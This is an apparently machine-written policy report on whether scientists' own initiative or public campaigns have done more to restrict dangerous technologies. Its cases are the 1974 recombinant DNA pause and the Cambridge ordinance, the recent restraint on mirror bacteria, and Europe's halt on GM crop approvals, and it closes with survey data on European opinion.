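# Grassroots pressure and elite initiative in past restrictions on dangerous technologies

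## What counts as a restriction, and how to tell who caused it

Scientists, governments and companies have on several occasions stopped or limited a technology that some people thought dangerous. Sometimes those in charge of the technology acted first, and sometimes officials granted a limit, or something close to it, after a public movement demanded one. Political scientists and historians still disagree about which route has contributed more to past restrictions. The question matters to anyone who wants a new limit today and has to choose between persuading officials and organising the public.

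Four cases supply most of the evidence.

- In 1974 a committee of American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers splice together from different organisms, and laboratories complied. The US National Institutes of Health replaced the pause with safety guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years.
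- Also in 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out.
- From 1996 campaigners in Europe fought the import and planting of genetically modified (GM) crops. In 1999 a group of governments announced that they would hold up new approvals, and the European Union approved no new GM crop for about five years.
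- In 1980 a short manifesto called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and millions of Americans voted for this "freeze" in local and state ballots. The two governments never agreed to it, but they opened arms talks in 1982 and in 1987 signed a treaty abolishing their land-based missiles of intermediate range.

### Restrictions and the people behind them

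A restriction is a rule, treaty or observed practice that stops or limits the development, testing or use of a technology. The definition includes practice because some effective limits have no law behind them. The biologists' pause of 1974, for example, was a de facto moratorium, a temporary halt that researchers observed although no law required it. A lasting constraint is a restriction that still limits what people do ten years after its adoption. Ten years is a convention, but it is long enough for the first alarm to fade and for the officials who made the rule to leave office.

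In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas surveyed a wider range of cases of technological restraint, which he defined as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

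Maas also collected long delays, many of which fall outside the definition of a restriction. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which arrived in 1733, because nobody had thought of it. English sawmills are a borderline case, because a practice limited the technology though no rule existed. For centuries, investors avoided mechanised mills because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

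Grassroots pressure is action by people without official power over a technology, such as protests, boycotts, petitions, referendums and lawsuits by campaign groups. Elite initiative is action begun by those who already have authority, expertise or control, such as scientists in the field, officials, heads of government and companies.

People do not always fit one category. Randall Forsberg, who began the nuclear freeze movement, is the hardest to classify. She started as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and soon became an editor and researcher there, according to *In Memoriam*, her obituary in Arms Control Today. She stayed until 1974 and later took a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, specialising in defence policy and arms control, according to Fredsakademiet's *Forsberg, Randall Caroline*. She wrote the freeze manifesto, a four-page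 paper, and published it through a research institute she had just founded.

Under a strict reading of the definitions, an expert began the freeze and the manifesto was an elite initiative. But Forsberg held no office and controlled no weapons, whereas the biologists of 1974 worked in the field that had to observe their pause. Many nuclear policy analysts overlooked her proposal at first. It spread because she and local organisers took it to churches, schools and private homes, and then to city councils and ballots. It makes sense to classify each action rather than the person. The freeze campaign is then a test of grassroots pressure, though a trained analyst had written its demand.

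### Three rival explanations

One explanation is that experts take the lead. Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, supplied its main concept, the epistemic community. This is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project.

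Haas described how such a network gains influence. Officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock, and turn to specialists. The specialists' account of causes and effects shapes what officials see as their country's interest and which options they consider. Members of the network then take posts in agencies and international secretariats, so their view outlasts the original crisis.

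Members of an epistemic community share both a cause and an understanding of how the problem works. Members of a profession such as economics share methods and causal ideas but not a cause, while members of a social movement share a cause but need not agree on how the problem works. Haas added that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. This test is demanding, and historians rarely get the chance to apply it.

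A second explanation is that public pressure caused the restriction. On this view, officials and companies changed course only when continuing with the technology began to lose them votes or sales, or to disrupt public order. The strongest evidence for this would be a restriction that officials adopted against the advice of their own scientists, or one that appeared only where campaigns were strong.

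The remaining explanation is that governments and companies act on their interests, accepting limits that burden them little or give them an advantage, for example because a firm has a substitute to sell or a rival state has to give up more. If this is right, resistance should weaken when compliance becomes less burdensome, whatever scientists and protesters are doing. Haas left room for this explanation by accepting that the distribution of power limits what expert networks can achieve. He also noted that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want and to share the blame if it fails. So when a government cites its scientists, that doesn't show that they persuaded it.

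All three explanations concern who caused a restriction, which is a separate question from how a demand reached policymakers. *Outside Lobbying* (Tresch, 2021) defines inside lobbying as dealing directly with policymakers through advisory boards, consultations or personal contacts. Outside lobbying tries to influence them indirectly by mobilising public opinion, through methods ranging from press releases and petitions to strikes and boycotts. Most groups use both, and companies can campaign in the press just as citizens' groups can sit on advisory boards, so the route does not identify who made the demand.

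Scholars disagree about whether combining inside work with public campaigning helps. Tresch reports the argument that a group may damage its inside work by campaigning in public. But Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on past protests against technologies, concluded that public mobilisation helped experts who pressed governments for stricter CFC rules in the 1980s and for the removal of nuclear weapons from Kazakhstan in the 1990s. Both views can be true if different people do the inside work and the public campaigning.

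### How to assign credit

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A campaign that began after a decision cannot have caused it, although officials may act early because they expect a campaign. But a campaign coming first is only weak evidence that it caused the decision. Two days after senators introduced a freeze resolution, the Reagan administration announced that it would propose strategic arms reductions. The announcement may have been a response to public pressure, or officials may have been preparing the proposal for months.

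Political scientists use the term "process tracing" for the close study of such sequences within one case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, classifies evidence by how strongly it can confirm or rule out an explanation. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. Evidence about timing usually provides this kind of test. Passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms an explanation, while failing one only weakens it. Some evidence only makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely, and a very small amount confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Collier warns against applying these classes rigidly, because how much a piece of evidence shows depends on what the researcher already knows.

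The strongest evidence of who caused a restriction mostly comes from internal records. A memo in which a minister writes that the party will lose seats without a ban is strong evidence of public pressure. The lack of such a memo is only weak evidence against it, because politicians seldom write down that they gave in to pressure. Public statements are even less useful, since a minister has good reason to cite the science and not mention the polls.

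Comparing countries can also help show who caused a restriction. Haas recommended comparing countries where an expert network was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before and after the network appeared. The same method works for protest. European and American regulators could read the same research on GM crops, so something else must explain any difference in their policies. The strength of the campaigns is one possible explanation, but Europe and the United States also differ in their farming, courts and approval procedures.

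The most exact way to state a claim of credit is as counterfactual influence: the probability of an outcome with a given actor's efforts, minus its probability without them. An invented example shows how it works. A country bans a new pesticide after its scientists have warned against the product and crowds have marched against it. Suppose that a study of similar countries puts the chance of a ban at these levels:

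| | No marches | Marches |
|---|---|---|
| No expert warning | 5% | 10% |
| Expert warning | 30% | 60% |

Given the warning, the marches raised the chance of a ban from 30% to 60%, so their counterfactual influence was 30 percentage points. It would be a mistake to subtract the 30% from 100% because the ban did happen, and credit the marches with 70 points. That treats the ban as certain once people marched, when it still had a 40% chance of failing. Harrison's essay at first contained this error, and a reader corrected it in a comment on *Efficacy of AI Activism*.

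The example also shows why credit can't be divided into shares. The marches added 30 points to the chance of a ban given the warning, but would have added only 5 without it. The warning added 50 points given the marches and would have added 25 on its own. Together they raised the chance by 55 points, from 5% to 60%. Adding 30 and 50 gives 80 because each made the other more effective, and the sum counts that extra effect twice.

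We can also ask, looking back, how likely it is that this particular ban needed the marches. If marches never deter a government from adopting a ban, then of 100 such countries with both a warning and marches, 60 adopt the ban, and 30 of those would have done so anyway. Half of the bans therefore needed the marches.

Nobody has such a table for real history. Harrison's corrected estimates of the influence of protest are judgements, more useful as a rough ranking than as measurements. They are 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt on GM approvals, 20 to 40 for Reagan's turn towards arms control and 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed. For CFCs, they are 5 to 25 points for national bans in the late 1970s and 1 to 10 for the stricter international rules from 1990. Harrison says openly that the estimates rest on a few hours of research per case, and had taken part in protests against AI.

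### Where the reasoning goes wrong

A study that looks only at successful restrictions cannot explain why they succeeded. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) demonstrates this problem using research on economic growth. Scholars had examined fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, found that all their governments tightly controlled labour, and concluded that such control helps growth. Geddes scored labour repression across a much larger set of developing countries. In East Asia alone, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In the full set they accounted for 7%, and more repression was associated with slightly slower growth.

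Scientists worried about almost every technology that was restricted, but they also worried about many that weren't, so their worry alone doesn't show that they caused a restriction. The nuclear freeze campaign is a useful comparison because its central demand failed.

Selection can also mislead in the other direction. Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog survey that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember new weapons and failed treaties but hear little about machines that were never built. Observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas found that cost, infighting and diplomatic bargaining explain many cases of restraint, and that concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure explains a few. The survey does not treat this record as a plan for AI. In 2022 Maas judged that several conditions behind past restraint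 were absent or weaker for AI, including strong public aversion, a single institution in charge, and a long development path with no profitable uses along the way.

With four main cases and three explanations that can combine, no comparison between cases holds all else equal, so this report relies heavily on evidence from within each case. Research on expert networks has a similar weakness. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most of it concentrates on groups of scientists and on single cases, and such studies cannot show how often expert networks fail.

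Causes also act together. In *Protest and Opportunity*, Kolb lists interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties alongside movements as likely influences on the same political change. One cause can also lead to another. Haas observed that a scientific finding may itself become the shock that reaches the news, alarms the public and pushes officials to act. Experts and public pressure are then both causes of the restriction. Collier accepts in his 2019 addendum to the process-tracing article that rival explanations need not exclude one another.

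*Consequences of Social Movements* (2008) raises further difficulties, including how to choose the period over which to measure an effect, unintended results, and movements that change their goals. The outcome may also differ from the demand. The freeze campaign, for example, asked for a halt and got a treaty that abolished some missiles and did not cover others.

Much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. Forsberg told the makers of WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the 1987 missile treaty was "largely a product of a response to these huge popular movements". She may have been right, but she had built one of those movements. The obituary that credits the freeze with changing Reagan's calculations appeared in the journal of the Arms Control Association, on whose board she had sat. Officials have the opposite incentive, since few want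 to admit that public pressure changed their decisions. Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interest, as when a campaigner credits the negotiators or a negotiator admits watching the polls.

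## The case for restraint led by scientists: recombinant DNA, 1973–1977

The pause on recombinant DNA research is the best-known example of scientists restraining themselves. People who favour expert leadership use it to argue that those who work with a technology see its dangers first, can stop at once without waiting for a law, and know enough to write rules that are strict only where the risk is high. Molecular biologists did all of this between 1971 and 1976. In the summer of 1976, however, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the subject, and their city council later passed stricter rules than the scientists' own.

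### What the biologists feared

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave "sticky" ends on the pieces, and to join pieces from unrelated organisms at those ends. To copy the new molecule, they built it around a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. They then put the molecule into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. By 1974 they had made *E. coli* copy DNA from a frog and a fruit fly.

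Much of the worry came from the use of *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A new gene might leave the laboratory in a worker's intestine and spread from there. If it made bacteria resistant to antibiotics, doctors might be unable to treat the infections that followed. If it came from a tumour virus, it might cause cancer. Scientists had no evidence that any of this would happen, but they could not rule it out.

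The alarm began with a project by Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. In December 1970 she started work on the tumour virus SV40. She proposed to join its DNA to a plasmid and put the result into bacteria, and other biologists began to object in the summer of 1971 (Yi 2025). One was Robert Pollack of the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe and postponed the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemical reagents and did not take a microbiologist's usual precautions. In January 1973 he organised a conference on laboratory hazards at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

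At this stage any danger existed only in the plans of a few laboratories, so no campaigner or official could have spotted it.

### From a letter to federal guidelines

In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, several speakers reported that they could now join DNA from very different sources. A majority of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Söll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote to the Academy on the majority's behalf that new viruses "of unpredictable nature" might result, and that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked only for a committee to study the problem, but they also made the concern public by publishing their letter in the journal *Science*.

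The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. The group had reason to hurry. Time's *Doomsday* reported that other researchers were asking for plasmids and that some planned the same tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist, later recalled that there were certain experiments "we didn't want to see … done at all".

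The group published its appeal that July. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those strains did not already have
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

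The signatories asked colleagues to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. Two of the eleven were Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done much to develop the technique.

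About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They included 52 scientists from outside the United States, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Most participants, though not all, voted to resume the work under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Physical containment included safety cabinets and sealed rooms. For biological containment, researchers would use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive or spread outside the laboratory. The organisers described four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

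| Level | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids | Copying DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds in bacteria |
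| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria | The riskiest work with genes that could make a microbe more dangerous |

The conference ended the pause for most experiments. Researchers could now work with animal viruses at the moderate containment level, and add antibiotic resistance to disease-causing bacteria at the moderate or high level. But the participants still opposed copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

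The containment levels rested on judgement. Berg and his co-organisers rated DNA from mammals and birds as riskier than DNA from frogs because warm-blooded animals seemed more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. That was a reasonable guess, but nobody had measured the risk. They conceded that their estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them up or down.

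The NIH advisory committee turned these recommendations into detailed rules over what Singer described as a year and a half of intensive work. An early draft drew many critical letters, mostly for being too lax. In December 1975 the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, considered public comments before issuing the guidelines in June 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

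Fredrickson's guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The guidelines banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of an organism containing recombinant DNA.

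### Why the halt held

The National Library of Medicine reports that biologists everywhere observed the 1974 pause, although many protested it. Several features of the field made compliance easier than it would be in others.

Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, because the technique was about a year old and newcomers depended on colleagues for plasmids. NIH also paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its support. It had no rules to enforce in 1974, but the Berg committee had publicly asked it to write some, and a researcher who ignored the appeal risked trouble with the next grant. Reputation probably mattered too, because the signatories included James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and other leaders of a small field in which everyone's work depended on colleagues' good opinion.

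The pause also caused little disruption. It covered only two types of experiment, and the promised meeting took place seven months after the appeal. No company had a product waiting, because the technique had no practical application yet.

An earlier attempt at restraint, made without such conditions, backfired. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing findings on nuclear fission. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that physicists who wanted credit for their discoveries refused, and that Szilard then persuaded some journals to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took them as confirmation that fission could produce weapons, and pressed their government harder to act. The biologists of 1974 also had professional rivals, but no government was racing to get their results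 first.

It is fairly clear that scientists caused the pause. They raised the concern, proposed the halt and carried it out two years before the Cambridge hearings. Without them, there would have been almost no chance of any halt in 1974.

### The Cambridge controversy

Harvard University planned to build a laboratory for P3 experiments, which require a room under negative pressure so that air flows in and not out. After a local weekly newspaper published an exposé, the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day NIH announced its guidelines. Residents packed City Hall, and high school students opened the evening by singing "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," Vellucci told them. He wanted a complete ban. The laboratory's opponents therefore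 had an elite ally, a person in office who supports a movement's demand and can act on it.

After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. In *Current Opinion* (1976), the Boston chapter of the activist group Science for the People objected that work at the lower levels would continue. The chapter argued that nobody had tested the official ranking of risks, and that if it was wrong, residents might be in more danger from the supposedly safer experiments, which had no physical barriers. The council later extended the moratorium by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

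The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed local residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor, with the city's health commissioner as chair. A letter to the council gives his reasons (City of Cambridge, 1976). He expected that if he appointed a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He also thought he would struggle to find scientists who had not already taken a side, because the dispute had begun among scientists.

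The board met twice a week through the autumn. It heard Harvard and MIT scientists explain their plans and watched supporters and critics debate. According to the local news site Cambridge Day, none of the board's members had done biological research, and they worked much like a jury. In December they agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with additions.

The council passed the ordinance on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* noted that even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban and lost, voted for it. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work, and added local conditions:

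- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train its staff. It was also supposed to include a community representative on its safety committee.
- P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria of at least EK2 grade. The council banned anything that NIH classed as more hazardous.
- Laboratories had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect escaped bacteria in their workers.
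- A new city committee reviewed every research proposal and inspected the laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their facility.

The Cambridge ordinance made rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Any tightening by NIH applied in the city at once, but laboratories needed the city committee's approval before they could use a lower containment level that NIH had assigned to an experiment.

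Cambridge's controls became law, although the National Library of Medicine's history states that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s did. Civic groups also worked out local rules in Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other university towns.

The strongest claim for the public's role, published in Issues in Science and Technology, is that the biologists' self-policing was only "a small part of a much larger process". The Cambridge record supports this on enforcement. Residents and councillors made the rules legally binding, extended them to private companies and secured outside inspection, none of which the scientists had done. But the claim understates how much the scientists shaped the content of the rules. The board adopted the NIH classification of experiments almost whole. Without that classification, more than seven months of hearings and meetings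 might well have ended in a ban or in nothing.

The same essay points out that Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and credits public participation with building the necessary trust. The ordinance at least did not drive the industry away, though Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway.

### Federal bills and mixed motives

Outside towns with their own rules, the NIH guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money. Companies could ignore them, and so could scientists with grants from other federal agencies. In 1977 Congress considered bills to close this gap, but none passed. One point of conflict was whether federal standards should replace local ones. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard pressed for federal control largely because of its friction with the city of Cambridge.

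Maxine Singer, who had co-signed the 1973 letter, was by then advising scientists on how to answer local opponents. Singer (1977) warned a colleague at the University of Washington that local regulation would produce a tangle of different rules. But she also wanted more federal control, with the NIH guidelines extended to all such research, including research in private industry.

Critics have long suspected that scientists regulated themselves to avoid outside regulation. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* quotes participants who feared "heavy legislation" if they failed to agree. The article is a weak source, but the motive is plausible for 1975, when journalists attended the conference, and well documented for 1977 by Harvard's lobbying.

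The scientists' wish to keep control of their own work explains their earlier steps less well. Berg postponed his own experiment in 1971, when no legislator was interested. In 1974 the signatories asked a government agency, NIH, to write guidelines. That would be an odd request if their main aim was to keep the government out, although they knew and trusted NIH. Fear of an accident best explains why the biologists stopped. The wish for control grew as other people began to claim a say. The scientists' later support for looser rules fits both motives, since experience had shown little danger and the rules were a burden.

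Historians have also criticised the agenda as narrow, because the scientists who set it chose to focus on accidents. The Asilomar statement contains nothing about biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. It mentions only that serious problems might arise later from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. The group Science for the People made a similar complaint in 1976. It demanded a halt that would also cover government and biological warfare research and last until the public had a way to decide such questions.

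Berg replied that a meeting of a few days had to deal with the immediate hazard, and that uses such as gene therapy were still far off. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, also presented the conference as the start of an exceptional era of public discussion of science policy. The reply is fair on gene therapy, which nobody could yet attempt, but less convincing on weapons. The first type of experiment in the Berg letter would have produced bacteria that resisted antibiotics or made toxins, properties useful to a weapons programme.

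### The warning against mirror life

Biologists have recently tried to repeat the approach of 1974 with mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules could take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life overwhelmingly uses only one. All known organisms have right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In principle it would work like an ordinary bacterium, but immune systems might fail to recognise it, many antibiotics might not affect it, and the viruses that kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

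Scientists first warned of the danger of mirror organisms in 1992, yet public agencies kept funding work towards them. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026). In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a long technical report, and urged that nobody create mirror bacteria. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes the report as a call for a moratorium. Some of the group had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it.

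Two months later, scientists gathered at Asilomar again to discuss the future of biotechnology, fifty years after the first meeting. ECOticias reports that nearly 100 experts there signed an appeal saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The appeal put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, and unlike the Berg committee, the signatories set no date for reconsidering.

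Several American funders have since said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and researchers have scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects. In February 2026 the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) stated that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria, but BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reported that by July no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. This amounts to a de facto moratorium on making the organism itself.

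Formal rules have been slower. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Ireland found in February 2026 that no major scientific body had put one in place. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. Others have suggested a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention, or legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell. In United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*, scientific advisers to the United Nations call for governments to agree on "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible.

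Researchers disagree about where those lines should go. Mirror versions of single molecules are fairly safe and could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome is harder to judge. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so a mirror one would help manufacturers produce mirror drugs but would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. At a US National Academies workshop, one speaker suggested the mirror ribosome as a possible red line, while another thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk.

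A few scientists doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argued that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Laboratories can test these claims without building a mirror organism, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants for such experiments.

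Expert initiative has again produced restraint without a mass movement, but under easier conditions than in 1974. The biologists who observed the Berg committee's pause gave up experiments that they could have started within weeks. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford et al., 2026) estimates that a mirror bacterium may be ten to thirty years away. It also has few obvious uses, so scientists give up little by promising not to make one. Synthetic ribosomes do have uses, and several groups are still trying to build them.

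## The case for public pressure: genetically modified crops in Europe, 1996–1999

European campaigners against GM crops opposed a technology with much stronger backing than recombinant DNA had in 1974 or mirror bacteria have now. Companies had finished products to sell, governments wanted a biotechnology industry, and regulators had approved the first crops. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999, one of the fastest early adoptions of any technology. Over the same three years, Europe's large supermarket chains dropped GM ingredients and EU governments stopped approving new crops.

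Europe's halt on genetically modified crops is the best evidence that public pressure can stop a technology without help from the experts who developed it. Most scientists in the field considered the crops safe, and nobody had shown that they had harmed anyone. Warnings from the technology's own developers, which explain the pause of 1974, cannot explain this halt.

### Two decades of small groups

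The movement began in the United States. Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, traced it to a few activists, citizens and academics who started criticising genetic engineering in the mid-1970s, almost as soon as it existed. For twenty years they had a tiny following, little money, no powerful political allies and hardly any press coverage, and they won no lasting major victory. But they did develop the argument that companies would own genes and control the seed supply, and that nobody could foresee the effects on health and nature.

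Schurman and Munro call such a group a "critical community", a term they take from the political scientist Thomas Rochon. Its members, like those of Haas's epistemic community, share an analysis of a problem, but they attack the policy establishment instead of helping it work better. Schurman and Munro argue that the movement of the 1990s would not have existed without this early thinking. That is plausible, because the arguments and the international contacts were ready when GM food arrived. But the same arguments had moved few people for two decades, so they do not explain why the movement grew when it did.

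European groups also spent the 1980s lobbying officials while most of the public knew little about the subject. In 1990 the European Community adopted a directive that required special approval for any organism made by genetic engineering, whereas American regulators generally judged the finished product. The European approach suited the campaigners, who considered the technique itself suspect, and it later gave them an approval process they could obstruct. In 1995 they helped persuade the European Parliament to reject a law on biotechnology patents by 240 votes to 188, although the Parliament passed a revised version two years later.

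### The alarms of 1996 to 1999

A trigger event is a publicised event that rapidly mobilises people, whether or not it shows real harm from the technology. Europe had several within three years.

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The first GM soya reached European ports that year. The American company Monsanto had engineered the beans to survive its weedkiller. Traders mixed them with ordinary beans, and many processed foods contained soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid them. Campaigners, who had mostly lobbied until then, began to block ships and destroy trial crops.

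In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. According to Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, the press at first treated this as a triumph, but within a day it was writing about "Hitler's dream", and within three days about eugenics and designer babies.

In August 1998, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. His institute suspended him. In February 1999 a group of scientists publicly took his side, and GM food became a leading story in the British press. Researchers for the UK Parliament later counted the newspaper articles about it week by week.

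None of these events was a warning shot, a trigger event in which the technology itself visibly does damage short of catastrophe. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, Dolly the sheep was not produced for food, and nobody had shown that the imported soya harmed anyone. Pusztai reported harm from a GM crop, but the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged his experiment flawed.

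Researchers disagree about how the press affected opinion. According to Mohorčich, Gaskell found that European coverage grew between 1993 and 1996, before opposition rose, and that European newspapers were not reliably more negative than American ones. Gaskell suggested that in disputes over technology, the amount of coverage itself turns people against the technology. Harrison thinks that the hostile tone mattered more. Gaskell's newspaper data stop in 1996, so they cannot rule out that tone mattered more in the British campaigns of 1999.

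### What the opinion surveys measured

Writers on the subject often say that opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Mohorčich gives these numbers, citing Schurman and Munro's 2010 book *Fighting for the Future of Food* and Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2000), in *Biotechnology and the European public*. The data come from two rounds of the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. The British figure for 1999 should be 53%, as it is in both Mohorčich's own table and Gaskell's.

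The percentages describe only the roughly half of the sample that Gaskell called the "decided public". Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether people wanted it encouraged. Gaskell counted as opponents those who thought GM food was risky, not useful and not morally acceptable, and did not want it encouraged. He counted as supporters those who found it useful, acceptable and worth encouraging, whether or not they thought it risky. He left out everyone who gave another combination of answers or skipped a question.

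The table shows opponents as a share of that group. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) contains the matching figures for support. The last column shows which governments signed the June 1999 statement against new approvals.

| Country | Opposed, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 | Signed in June 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | Yes |
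| Austria | 69% | 70% | No |
| France | 46% | 65% | Yes |
| Denmark | 57% | 65% | Yes |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% | No |
| Britain | 33% | 53% | No |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | No |
| Italy | 39% | 51% | Yes |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | No |
| Portugal | 28% | 45% | No |
| Ireland | 27% | 44% | No |
| Finland | 23% | 31% | No |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | No |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | No |

Across the EU, opponents of GM food rose from 39% to 53% of the decided public. As a share of everyone interviewed, they rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21% and many people moved into the undecided or inconsistent group. The loss of support still mattered to politicians, because few voters would now thank them for defending GM food.

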